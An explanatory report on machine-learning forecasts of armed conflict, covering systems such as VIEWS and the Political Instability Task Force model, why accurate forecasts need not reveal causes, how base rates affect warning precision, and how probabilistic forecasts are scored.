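# Acting on accurate but unexplained machine forecasts of conflict and crisis

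## What conflict forecasts predict, and what they leave unexplained

Conflict forecasting uses statistics and machine learning to estimate where political violence will break out or worsen, usually over the next few months or years. For a long time, most quantitative research on war tried to explain past conflicts, and few scholars checked whether their models could predict new ones. *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction* (Mittermaier and Gottwick, 2026) dates this change to the last decade and a half, when better data and cheaper computing let researchers use machine learning to find patterns. Governments, UN agencies and relief organisations now consult these forecasts, and similar systems predict famine.

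A conflict forecast is usually a number, such as a 30% chance of fighting or 2,000 expected deaths. Most of these forecasts are causally opaque, meaning that they give the risk of an event without showing which action would change that risk. This doesn't matter for some decisions, but for others the decision maker also needs to know how to change the risk, and a better forecasting record does not provide that information.

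### From data to forecast

Every system starts from a record of past violence, which data projects build one event at a time, mostly from news reports. Forecasters then add up the events or deaths by month or year, either for whole countries or for the cells of a grid, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator. They combine these totals with measures of population, income, political institutions, geography and climate. Choosing and reconciling these sources is often most of the work, according to Mittermaier and Gottwick.

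Some systems also use news coverage. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, describe the method behind their website ConflictForecast, which began with more than four million newspaper articles. A topic model, an algorithm that groups words that often occur together, calculates what share of each month's coverage of a country concerns subjects such as trade or international relations. A fall in a subject's share can be as informative as a rise. The collection has since passed five million articles, and *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* describes regular forecasts for over 170 countries and about 65,000 grid cells.

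An algorithm then searches for patterns that connect the inputs at one date with violence at a later one. Modellers test these patterns by withholding some of the data, often the latest year, and scoring the forecasts against it. A predictive model is one judged by how well it forecasts cases it was not fitted to.

A conflict forecast may be a probability of violence or a number of deaths. VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, issues monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. In late 2025, PRIO published central estimates for 2026 of 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine, and 4,300 in Sudan (PRIO 2025). The estimate for Sudan had more than doubled within a month.

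Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that a single predicted death toll leaves out much about the risk. In their data, 87% of country-months and 99% of grid-cell months have no conflict deaths, while a few have very many. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but they require very different preparations. Hegre and colleagues therefore asked competing research teams to forecast full probability distributions.

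PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), an annual report to a fund that supports the project, says the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, partly for internal planning. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is working with the VIEWS team on a scheme to release money ahead of food crises, which had not started when PRIO reported. The team rarely learns how its forecasts affect decisions, because the subject is politically sensitive. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, from ESCWA, the UN regional commission for the Arab states, says the forecasts can complement the qualitative assessments that UN staff already make.

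### Two kinds of opacity

People who call a forecast a black box may mean model opacity or causal opacity. Model opacity is the difficulty of seeing how a model got from its inputs to its number. ConflictForecast, for example, uses a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits, and nobody can follow that by eye. Causal opacity is not knowing what would change the outcome, and understanding how the model works does not resolve it.

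The European Union's Global Conflict Risk Index makes the point neatly, because it has almost no model opacity. Halkia, Ferri and colleagues (2017), in *The Global Conflict Risk Index (GCRI) Regression model*, print the 2017 version of its regression in full: 24 variables from 14 public datasets, eight equations, every coefficient. The probability of conflict comes from a logistic regression,

$$p = \frac{e^{z}}{1+e^{z}}, \qquad z = a_0 + a_1X_1 + \dots + a_nX_n$$

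where the $X$s are a country's scores on the variables and the $a$s are weights fitted to data from 1989 to 2011. In the equation for violent conflict over national power, the weight on recent internal conflict is 0.21. Each extra point on that variable's ten-point scale therefore multiplies the odds of conflict in the next four years by about 1.23. Anyone with the data and a calculator can retrace a country's score.

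A foreign minister could not learn what to do from these equations. Recent violence has already happened, and an envoy cannot alter population size or the share of young adults. Halkia and colleagues describe all 24 variables as relatively stable from year to year. Governments can try to reduce corruption, but the equations don't show whether that would prevent conflict. Corruption has a weight of −0.26 in the equation for the probability of national conflict and +0.16 in the one for subnational conflict. If these weights were effects, the same change in corruption would make one kind of conflict more likely and the other less likely. That could be true, but the regression is no evidence for it, because when two dozen inputs rise and fall together, the weight on each depends on which others are in the equation. Halkia and colleagues nonetheless describe positive weights as "reinforcing" and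 negative ones as "hindering", which a reader could easily take as advice.

When nobody can read a model directly, researchers have tools that partly explain its forecasts afterwards. The most common in this field is the SHAP value, which measures how much an input moved a forecast. It comes from game theory, where the original problem was dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose a model's average forecast is a 6% risk of violence and its forecast for one district is 20%. SHAP values split the 14-point difference among the inputs: perhaps 9 points for past violence, 4 for low trust in local government and 1 for lost farmland. The values add up exactly to the difference, so an analyst can total them for a group of inputs.

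Mittermaier and Gottwick forecast communal violence in West Africa, such as the clashes between farmers and herders in Nigeria. They trained random forests on data from 2012 to 2019 and tested them on 2020, grouping the inputs into environmental conditions, governance and past conflict. The environmental and governance inputs each improved the forecasts when the model had no conflict data, but added practically nothing once it included past conflict. In the full model, governance still had a larger share of the SHAP values than the environment, with trust in local government and in traditional leaders at the top.

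A SHAP value does not measure causal effect, which is the difference an action or event makes to an outcome compared with what would have happened without it. The SHAP values therefore don't show that a programme to build trust would prevent violence. People may distrust their local government because it failed to stop the last massacre, in which case low trust helps identify dangerous districts but doesn't make them dangerous. Mittermaier and Gottwick explain the vanishing contribution of the other inputs by saying that past conflict already reflects the effects of governance and environment. Past conflict may therefore be the best predictor because it reflects the effects of other causes, but it is also the only input that no policy can change.

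Causal knowledge can also exist without an interpretable model. A randomised trial could show that a mediation programme reduces killings even if nobody understood why it worked. A decision maker looking for something they can change to affect the outcome needs that kind of evidence more than an explanation of how the forecasting model works.

### The umbrella and the rain dance

Some decisions can be made well without knowing how to change the outcome. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with two decisions about rain. Someone facing a drought who must decide whether to pay for a rain dance has to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work only has to know whether rain is likely.

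They put the difference into a formula. Let $Y$ be the outcome (rain), $X_0$ the action and $\pi(X_0, Y)$ the payoff, which depends on both. The gain from doing a little more of the action is

$$\frac{d\pi(X_0,Y)}{dX_0} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}}_{\text{causation}}$$

The first term is the direct benefit of the action with the outcome held fixed. An umbrella is very useful in a downpour and a nuisance in sunshine, so this term depends on $Y$, and the decision maker needs a forecast of $Y$. The second term multiplies how much the outcome matters by how much the action changes it. That last factor, $\partial Y/\partial X_0$, is a causal effect, which a forecast of rain does not provide. The second term is zero for umbrellas because they do not affect the weather. A rain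 dance is useful only through the rain it might bring, so its first term is zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues use a case from American medicine to show how useful the first term can be. A hip or knee replacement means months of painful recovery, and it is futile if the patient dies within the year. Using insurance claims from before the operation, they predicted which patients would die between one and twelve months after it. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth that the model ranked as riskiest. The forecast can inform the decision whether to operate without showing how to prolong anyone's life. They excluded deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them, which would have made the causal term relevant again.

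Aid agencies move staff out, stock warehouses near a border and line up money before a war. Much of this work is like carrying an umbrella, because it prepares for the event without preventing it. Hegre and colleagues think such preparation is a more realistic use of conflict forecasts than preventing escalation. The analogy is limited because Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the payoff function is known, as it is for umbrellas, which keep people dry. Whether food stored in a particular town will reach hungry people once fighting starts is a causal question, though a different one from what would prevent the fighting.

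Mueller and Rauh argue that a government trying to prevent wars needs to know both what its interventions achieve and where wars are likely, since a costly policy may not be worth its price if the government has to apply it everywhere. In this report, a prediction policy problem is any decision whose best choice depends on a forecast of the outcome, whether or not the action changes that outcome. Deciding whether to evacuate an embassy and deciding whether to send peacekeepers are both examples, but the second also depends on whether peacekeepers work.

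### Why an accurate model can mislead about causes

A model can forecast wars well without capturing what causes them, so its weights are not necessarily good estimates of the second term. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, the statistician Galit Shmueli (2010) defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as their use to predict new or future observations. In explanatory modelling, the fitted function represents a causal relationship, is based on theory and is used to test an existing hypothesis, whereas in predictive modelling it represents an association, is based on data and is used to predict new cases.

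Explanation and prediction also differ in which errors they tolerate. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the randomness of the outcome, the square of the model's bias, and the variance that comes from fitting the model to a limited sample. Researchers who want to explain an outcome try to reduce bias, while forecasters try to minimise bias and variance together and will accept a little more of one for a lot less of the other. A "wrong" model can therefore predict better than the true one. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a regression estimates one coefficient as 1 ± 0.001 and another as 4 ± 10. Shrinking the second towards zero improves the forecasts, because it is mostly noise, but the coefficient is then no longer an unbiased estimate. Machine-learning methods routinely shrink estimates in this way.

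Even a perfect predictive model with unlimited data would be subject to confounding, which arises when a third factor influences both the action and the outcome. In Shmueli's example, a study that relates health insurance to doctor visits but leaves out how ill people are will mix the effect of being insured with the effect of being ill. The same thing happens in conflict whenever help goes where the danger is greatest.

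Suppose there are 100 crises, 50 severe and 50 mild. Without peacekeepers, a severe crisis has a 60% risk of turning into war and a mild one has a 10% risk. Peacekeepers cut the risk by a third in both kinds, to 40% and 6.7%. Because severe crises are more likely to turn into war, the UN sends peacekeepers to 40 of them and to only 5 of the mild ones.

| | With a mission | Risk | Expected wars | Without a mission | Risk | Expected wars |
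|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 40% | 16 | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Mild | 5 | 6.7% | 0.3 | 45 | 10% | 4.5 |
| All | 45 | 36% | 16.3 | 55 | 19% | 10.5 |

War follows in about 36% of the crises with a peacekeeping mission and 19% of those without one. Peacekeepers help in every case, but the totals make them appear to nearly double the risk of war.

The 36% and the 19% are conditional probabilities, written $P(\text{war} \mid \text{mission})$ for crises with a mission. They give the frequency of war among crises that received a mission and among those that did not. A decision about sending missions requires interventional probabilities, written $P(\text{war} \mid do(\text{mission}))$ for sending one. These give the frequency of war if every crisis received a mission, or if none did, regardless of severity. With missions everywhere, the risk would be 40% in half the crises and 6.7% in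 the other half, or 23% overall. With no missions, it would be 35%. Sending missions would therefore lower the risk of war, even though war is more common among the crises that receive them.

A predictive model that has the presence of a mission as an input, but no measure of severity, will forecast a higher risk of war when peacekeepers are there. The forecast will be correct, because their presence is a sign that the UN thinks the crisis is bad. The model's probabilities will match the observed frequencies, and the mission's SHAP value will show that it raises the predicted risk. More data would only confirm the rates of 36% with a mission and 19% without one. But if a government withdrew the peacekeepers because of the model, the expected number of wars would rise from about 27 to 35.

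In this invented case, comparing severe crises with severe ones and mild with mild reveals the benefit of a third. Real datasets seldom allow such a clean comparison, because diplomats judge how serious a crisis is from private conversations, troop movements and experience, little of which is recorded in a form that statisticians can use.

Help does not necessarily do the most good in the riskiest cases. In the example it does, since a mission averts 20 wars per hundred severe crises and about 3 per hundred mild ones. That follows from the assumption that peacekeepers cut every risk by the same proportion. If they worked only in mild crises, a perfect ranking by risk would send them where they were useless. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) reaches a similar general result with a theoretical model of a practitioner trying to help students or patients. In the model, predicting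 the outcome never gives the best choice among interventions unless a single action is decisive. Measuring the underlying conditions that particular actions can change does considerably better. On this view, a country's risk score would be less useful to a mediator than knowing whether the trouble is an unpaid army or a disputed election.

### Scores, and the trouble with rare events

A forecast's accuracy depends on the score used. Yes-or-no warnings can be scored on precision, the share of warnings that prove right, and recall, the share of events that were preceded by a warning. Lowering the threshold for a warning raises recall but usually lowers precision, so neither figure means much without the other.

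Most models produce a graded risk, which researchers often evaluate using the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the months it gives a 10% risk should see violence. A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, a model that gives every country the same long-run average risk is well calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5, so it doesn't help anyone decide where to look.

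All of this interacts with the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases considered. Mueller and Rauh count any month with at least one death from armed violence as conflict, and they forecast only onset, the start of violence in a place that was at peace. Right after a conflict stops, the chance that killing resumes in a given month is close to 40%. It falls to about 0.5% after two years of peace and about 0.2% after ten. This tendency of countries that have had violence to relapse into it is called the conflict trap.

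Suppose a model has a recall of 80% and raises a false alarm in 10% of the months when nothing happens. That sounds respectable. At a base rate of 0.5%, 10,000 country-months contain 50 onsets, and the model warns of 40 of them. It also gives a false warning in 995 of the 9,950 quiet months. Of 1,035 warnings, 40 are right, or about 4%. With the same recall and the same rate of false alarms at the other two base rates, the results are these:

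| Situation | Base rate | Right warnings | False warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict has just ended | 40% | 3,200 | 600 | 84% |
| After two years of peace | 0.5% | 40 | 995 | 4% |
| After ten years of peace | 0.2% | 16 | 998 | 2% |

The AUC of these yes-or-no warnings, counting ties as half, is 0.85 in every row, so a reader who knew only the AUC could not tell whether a warning was nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that prove correct, is an even worse guide. At the 0.5% base rate, the model is right in 90% of months, but a forecaster who always predicted peace, and so never gave a warning, would be right in 99.5%.

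A high score may therefore come mostly from the easy part of the problem, predicting violence where it has recently occurred. Almost 90% of the onsets in Mueller and Rauh's data fall within two years of earlier violence, so flagging every country with recent killings would catch nearly all of them, but diplomats would learn nothing new. Rød, Gåsste and Hegre (2024) found in *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* that systems with quite different designs largely agree on the countries at highest risk, and the link to recent violence may be part of the reason. Mueller and Rauh call outbreaks in countries without a recent history of violence the "hard problem", and they test their model separately on hard cases, meaning possible onsets in countries with no conflict deaths in the previous ten years.

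A system with a precision of 4% has not necessarily failed. If it assigns a 4% risk to each flagged month, and violence follows in about 4 out of 100 such months, it is well calibrated, although the word "warning" is misleading. The flagged months are nearly eight times as dangerous as the average month. Whether that justifies a response depends on what the response would cost and how much harm it would prevent.

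## The Political Instability Task Force and the causes that did not predict

The Central Intelligence Agency has funded academic research on forecasting the breakdown of states since the 1990s. According to slides by Parus Analytics, a forecasting consultancy, the original State Failure Task Force ran from 1994 to 2001, its successor, the Political Instability Task Force, began in 2002, and forecasting models have been in active use since about 2005. The Task Force's best-known model appeared in 2010 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, by Goldstone, Bates and colleagues. It used four facts about a country to forecast whether the country would become unstable two years later, and the paper reports an accuracy of over 80%. Adding many of the supposed causes of civil war did not improve these forecasts, and researchers still disagree about whether that is evidence against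 those causes.

### A model with four variables

Instability here means civil war, genocide, or a sudden collapse of democracy or central authority. Goldstone and colleagues found that one small model worked for both civil wars and the collapse of democracies. They had expected to need a different model for each kind of instability, with many variables and complicated interactions. They tested a long list of variables from theories of conflict and kept only those that helped separate countries heading for instability from countries that stayed stable. A variable could be statistically significant and still fail this test. They also tried neural networks, which forecast hardly better than simple regressions.

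| Variable | Comparison | Odds of instability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Type of regime | Partial democracy with factionalism, against full autocracy | 37 |
| Conflict nearby | Four or more bordering states with major armed conflict, against fewer | 22 |
| Infant mortality | Country at the 75th percentile, against one at the 25th | 6.6 |
| State-led discrimination | Severe discrimination against at least one minority, against none | 1.9 |

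The larger figures are very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 13.5 to 101. A partial democracy with factionalism chooses its leaders in competitive elections, but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, as in Thailand before its 2006 coup. The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the data on factionalism count low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, so the model was partly using existing violence to predict later violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of protest and unrest, which left the odds for each regime type almost unchanged.

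Goldstone and colleagues saw hope for policy because governments can sometimes reform political institutions, whereas they can't change mountainous terrain and can't do much about population size or income in the short term. They also warned that reform often destabilises a country, since a country moving from autocracy to democracy can pass through the most dangerous category in the table. The odds ratios don't establish what a particular reform would do. Rulers may open up politics because they are already losing control, in which case one crisis produces both the partial democracy and the instability that follows. Similarly, if infant mortality predicts instability because it reflects poverty and weak government, a vaccination campaign could lower it without making a coup any less likely.

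### What 80% accuracy meant in practice

The Task Force borrowed its research design from medicine, where researchers study a rare disease by comparing patients with similar healthy people. For every country that became unstable, Goldstone and colleagues drew three stable countries, called controls, at random from the same region and year. If an African state collapsed in 1969, they compared its 1967 data with 1967 data from three African states that had been stable from at least 1965 to 1971. This gave them 117 onsets of instability and 351 controls. They repeated the draw three times to check that the results didn't depend on which controls they drew.

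They then ranked the cases by risk and chose the cut-off that made the model about equally accurate for onsets and for controls. In the typical draw, it classified 80.3% of the onsets and 81.8% of the controls correctly. These figures are easy to misread because a quarter of the cases in the matched sample are onsets, whereas instability began in only 1.9% of all country-years from 1955 to 2003. The odds that a warning is right depend on both the model and the base rate:

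$$\text{odds that a warning is right} = \frac{\text{onsets}}{\text{stable cases}} \times \frac{\text{share of onsets flagged}}{\text{share of stable cases flagged}}$$

The second fraction is about 4.4 in the matched sample. Multiplying it by the sample's odds of an onset, 1 to 3, gives odds of about 1.5 to 1 that a warning is correct, which is a precision of 59%. Among all countries, where the odds of an onset are closer to 1 to 58, about 7% of the same model's warnings would be correct.

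Goldstone and colleagues also ran the model on every eligible country from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they estimated the weights from earlier data only and flagged the riskiest fifth of countries.

| | Matched sample | All eligible countries, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Onsets | 117 | 21 |
| Stable cases | 351 | 1,225 |
| Onsets flagged | 94 (80%) | 18 (86%) |
| Stable cases flagged | 64 (18%) | 233 (19%) |
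| Precision | 59% | 7% |

The model ranked countries as well in the second test as in the first, and finding 18 of 21 onsets in a fifth of the world is useful. But an official who acted on every warning would have responded to about 13 false alarms for each onset. The two tests differed even more in the riskiest tenth, where 87% of cases in the matched samples became unstable, compared with about 11% among all countries (14 onsets in roughly 125 country-years). Some of the false alarms were only early, since Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half the countries entering the riskiest tenth become unstable within five years.

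The second test was also not fully independent. Although the weights came from earlier years, the researchers had chosen the four variables using data up to 2003, which included all but four of the 21 onsets. Three of those four fell in the riskiest fifth, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, later found that the model's predictive power had peaked in this test period and was relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the drivers of instability change over time. If so, users can't assume that a model that forecast well in one decade will do so in the next.

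### Significant variables that forecast badly

The Task Force's model did well without many of the factors scholars had linked to civil war. Income per head, economic growth, inflation, inequality, ethnic diversity, oil exports, mountainous terrain and the share of young people added nothing significant. Two influential theories relied on some of these variables. Fearon and Laitin (2003) argued that civil wars break out where conditions favour insurgents, such as a weak state and terrain where rebels can hide. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler emphasised economic opportunity, including natural resources that rebels can loot to pay for a war.

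Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke tested both as forecasting models in *The Perils of Policy by P-value* (2010). They used the original data and counted how many onsets each model gave a probability above 50%. Fearon and Laitin's model did so for none of 107 onsets, and Collier and Hoeffler's for 3 of 46. The three researchers then removed one variable at a time to see how much the forecasts worsened. Population and income per head mattered most, while some variables with statistically significant coefficients made almost no difference.

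A model can correctly identify countries in great danger and still score zero at a 50% threshold, because even a 15% risk of civil war in a given year is very high. Ward used other thresholds as well when he returned to Fearon and Laitin's model with another team. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues 2013) applied the model to data from 1999 and compared the results with the wars of 2000–2009, letting each country's risk accumulate for as long as it stayed at peace. Only two of the 33 onsets had a probability above 50%. Both were in Nigeria, where an estimated risk of 15% in a single year accumulated to a 54% chance of at least one war over five years. With a threshold of 10%, the model caught 15 of the 33 onsets and raised 256 false alarms, so 5.5% of its warnings were correct.

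That precision is close to the Task Force's 7%, and both models flagged about a fifth of country-years, but recall was 45% for Fearon and Laitin's model and 86% for the Task Force's. Ward's test was harder because it used increasingly old data and looked only at civil wars. Goldstone and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving both sets of variables the same matched cases. Fearon and Laitin's variables identified 71% of the onsets of instability, against 82% for the Task Force's. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that Fearon and Laitin never set out to forecast, but they criticize scholars and officials for drawing policy advice from the coefficients without checking whether the model could predict where wars would start.

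A significant coefficient can add little to a forecast because significance depends partly on the amount of data. Suppose that half of 10,000 country-years have some risk factor, and that war breaks out in 2% of those (100 onsets) and in 1.4% of the rest (70 onsets). If the factor made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 50, so most journals would accept it as significant. Risk is also more than 40% higher with the factor, a substantial effect if it is causal. But the factor is nearly useless for forecasting. A forecaster who knew only this factor would never put the risk above 2%. It is present before 59% of the onsets, but also in 50% of the country-years without one, which gives an AUC of about 0.54.

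The same seems to be true of commodity prices, which are central to economists' research on the causes of conflict. A fall in the price of a crop can make fighting more attractive than farming, while a rise in the price of oil gives rebels more to fight over. A war in one small exporter seldom moves world prices, so researchers can rule out that the violence caused the price change. Mueller and Rauh combined the prices of 60 commodities with each country's exports and found that this data did not forecast outbreaks well. They think the causes that economists have identified are typically poor predictors. The effect of world prices is easier to isolate than that of many other causes, but it may still be small compared with everything else that starts a war.

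### The dispute over theory

These failures raised the question of whether theories of conflict help forecasters. Blair and Sambanis (2020) argued in *Forecasting Civil Wars* that the theories had failed because researchers tested them with the wrong variables. National income and terrain change too slowly to show when a war will start. Theories of escalation concern what governments and their opponents do to each other in the weeks and months before a war. Automated collections of news reports now record such actions in more than 300 categories. Blair and Sambanis built a small model from the actions central to these theories. They reported that it forecast the onset of civil war better than models whose variables were chosen from the data without a theory and models based on slow-changing national characteristics.

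Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, disputed the calculation. An AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of onsets caught against the share of false alarms as the threshold for a warning falls. With few onsets, the curve rises in a few large steps. Blair and Sambanis had replaced these steps with a smooth curve, which requires an assumption about its shape and can change the area. Beger and colleagues used the stepped curve, corrected what they regarded as other mistakes, and found that several of the models without a theory now did better.

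In their rejoinder, *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, Blair and Sambanis (2021) called smoothing a minor technical question and the choice between the two curves subjective. They added more performance measures and concluded that their model did "as well as or better" than the alternatives, which is a weaker claim than their original one that it outperformed them. A ranking that can change with how the curve is drawn is poor evidence for either side, and a government choosing a forecasting system could reasonably treat the models as tied.

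The two teams disagree less about what forecasts are for. Blair and Sambanis want forecasters to test whether theory is useful, and Beger and colleagues regard predictive modelling as a good way to test theories. Blair and Sambanis also quote a stronger claim, made in 2000 by Nathaniel Beck, Gary King and Langche Zeng, that causal theories which cannot forecast are of "dubious validity and marginal value".

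Mittermaier and Gottwick's forecasts of communal violence in West Africa show how hard it is to tell whether adding a variable improves a forecast. Once their models included past violence, adding environmental conditions or governance often changed the results less than rerunning the same model did. Reruns differ because the models are random forests, which have a random component. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) likewise found that models using only recent violence match or beat more complex ones.

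In the West African results, which theory looks better also depends on how they are compared. Without data on past violence, environmental inputs improved the forecasts more than governance inputs did, but in the full model governance had larger SHAP values. Mittermaier and Gottwick prefer the SHAP values because a model that leaves out past violence represents the region poorly. An aid agency could cite the first result to justify spending on drought and the second to justify spending on local government, although neither measures a causal effect.

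### Why a cause may fail to predict

Suppose that bad local government causes violence and that violence, once it starts, tends to continue. Half of 1,000 districts have been badly governed for a decade. As a result, 40% of the badly governed districts have seen fighting, compared with 10% of the well-governed ones. Districts with past fighting have a 50% risk of violence next year and the others have a 2% risk, regardless of how they are governed now.

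| Government over the past decade | Districts | With past fighting | Expected to be violent next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 500 | 200 | 106 |
| Good | 500 | 50 | 34 |

A forecaster who knows where there has been fighting cannot improve the forecast by also learning which districts are badly governed. Yet bad government is responsible for about half the violence. If all 1,000 districts had been well governed, 68 would be violent next year instead of 140. In this example, however, a reform today would come too late to affect next year's violence.

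Whether a variable adds anything to a model also depends on which others are already in it. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, by Bazzi and colleagues, used two decades of detailed local data from Colombia and Indonesia. It found that detailed histories of violence gave the best forecasts, but that rich social and economic data "substitute well" for those histories. When two sets of inputs carry much the same information, whichever is added second will seem to contribute little. Income per head may have dropped out of the Task Force's model because infant mortality already reflected much of the difference between rich and poor countries.

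Other causes are too widespread to help with prediction. Fearon and Laitin didn't deny that grievances motivate rebels, but they found that measures of grievance didn't distinguish the countries where civil war broke out, since grievances are common in peaceful countries too. The Task Force matched onsets with controls from the same region and year, so a cause that affected a whole region at once couldn't distinguish them either.

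A cause can also fail to predict an outcome because someone is counteracting it. A good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather, so neither the cold outside nor the heat from the radiator predicts the room's temperature, although both affect it. If diplomats sent the most help to the most dangerous crises and the help worked, both the danger and the help could look irrelevant to the outcome.

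Failure to predict therefore cannot rule out a cause, but it is evidence against some claims. If a theory holds that falling export prices are the main reason wars start when and where they do, prices should forecast a good share of those wars, at least in a model without competing inputs. Gleditsch (2022) argues in *One without the Other?* that a policy recommendation is itself a prediction, because it is a claim about future consequences. The prediction to test is what will happen if a government follows the advice.

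Some researchers would nonetheless use forecasts to narrow the search for causes. Vision of Humanity's *Predicting Civil Conflict with Machine Learning* describes a study that ranked 58 possible correlates of civil conflict by how much forecasts five years ahead worsened when each was left out. The article argues that variables which cannot predict conflict cannot cause it, so the search for causes and policy levers should begin with the best predictors. Rainfall, trade shocks and income inequality did not make the top ten, and the article concludes that they are unlikely to be immediate causes.

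The word "immediate" matters because the same article accepts that rainfall helps cause conflict through one of the variables that did make the list, so rainfall is a cause that the ranking missed. The article also claims that changing the best predictors will "by definition" do most to change the risk of conflict, which would be true only if their predictive power were entirely causal. It acknowledges this problem for income, with a joke about parachuting cash into a war zone.

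The method has some merit for drawing up a first list of candidates. Researchers can't run a careful causal study of 58 variables, and strong predictors at least show where the risk is concentrated. The method becomes a problem when the ranking is used to discard candidates. In this study the top predictor was existing conflict, so the article's advice is to stop the fighting before trying anything else. A mediator would still need to know how to stop it, and the answer could involve a variable ranked near the bottom or an action that none of the 58 variables measured.

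## VIEWS: how accurate conflict forecasts are when tested on the future

The Task Force and its critics mostly tested their models on wars that had already happened. VIEWS publishes its forecasts in advance, so anyone can later compare them with events. In 2023 its team also invited other researchers to forecast the same future year under common rules. The published results suggest that today's systems locate continuing violence fairly well, but that it is surprisingly hard to do better than assuming next year will resemble last year.

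### What VIEWS forecasts

VIEWS forecasts how many people will die each month in state-based conflict, which means fighting in which at least one side is a government. It makes forecasts for every country, but forecasts for individual grid cells only in Africa and the Middle East. The death counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which records organised violence around the world.

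Besides past violence, the inputs include measures of democracy, schooling, employment and infant mortality. The system trains many models on different groups of inputs and combines their forecasts into one, called an ensemble. Combining helps when the models make different mistakes, because some of the mistakes cancel out. The VIEWS team combined the entries to an earlier competition, held in 2020, and the ensemble did better than the average entry (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022, *United they stand*). That is a modest achievement, but a useful one, because users can't know beforehand which model will do best.

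The VIEWS forecasts are free, and in 2025 about 2,300 people downloaded them from the UN's humanitarian data platform. PRIO judges that they have contributed to faster or better-targeted aid to a "moderate extent". But it rarely learns how organisations use them, so their usefulness is much less well documented than their accuracy.

### The 2023/24 prediction challenge

The challenge called for probability distributions partly because, as Hegre and colleagues argue, a single-number forecast is least informative just before a war. Tension can last for years before fighting starts, so even in a country close to war, the most likely death toll for next month is zero.

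Thirteen teams entered 24 models in the contest, which the German foreign ministry paid for. Some teams used only each country's record of deaths. Others searched the past for sequences that resembled the latest months, or trained the kind of neural network that underlies language models. The team behind ConflictForecast added topics from the news. David Randahl and Johan Vegelius defined several conflict states in advance and estimated the chance of moving from one to another. Their program then simulated many possible paths for each country, drawing each month's death toll from those typical of the conflict state it was in. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (Randahl and Vegelius, 2024) reports that an early evaluation put this model among the best in the contest.

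Each team made two sets of forecasts. The first covered the years 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the October before each year. The second covered July 2024 to June 2025, which had not begun when the final entries came in on 23 June 2024. The second set matters because researchers can adjust a model, even unintentionally, until it fits the years they test it on. Hegre and colleagues describe how one team chose the number of past months to use for each country by finding which number scored best on the test set. The team's scores for those years are bound to overstate its model's accuracy. However, the second set covers only one year, and scores vary greatly between years.

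### How to score a probability distribution

The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let $F(x)$ be the forecast probability of $x$ deaths or fewer, and let $y$ be the number of people who actually died. The score is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}(x \ge y)\big)^2\,dx$$

where $\mathbf{1}(x \ge y)$ is 0 for every number below the actual toll and 1 from there upwards. A perfect forecast scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

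Suppose a month can bring either no deaths or exactly 100, and a forecaster gives a 10% chance of 100. Then $F(x)$ is 0.9 for every number from 0 up to 100. If nobody dies, the gap between forecast and truth is 0.1 over that whole range, and the score is $0.1^2 \times 100 = 1$. If 100 people die, the gap is 0.9 and the score is $0.9^2 \times 100 = 81$. Other forecasts work out like this:

| Forecast chance of 100 deaths | Score if nobody dies | Score if 100 die | Average if 1 month in 10 is violent | Average if 1 month in 100 is violent |
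|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9.81 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1 | 81 | 9 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

In both of the right-hand columns, the forecaster who gives the true frequency has the best average, so forecasters do best by giving honest probabilities. When violence is rare, as in the last column, knowing the true frequency barely improves the score. Someone who knows that the risk is 1% scores 0.99, and someone who always predicts peace scores 1.00. To do much better, a forecaster has to know which months will be violent. In the challenge's grid data, only about 1% of cell-months in the test years had any deaths.

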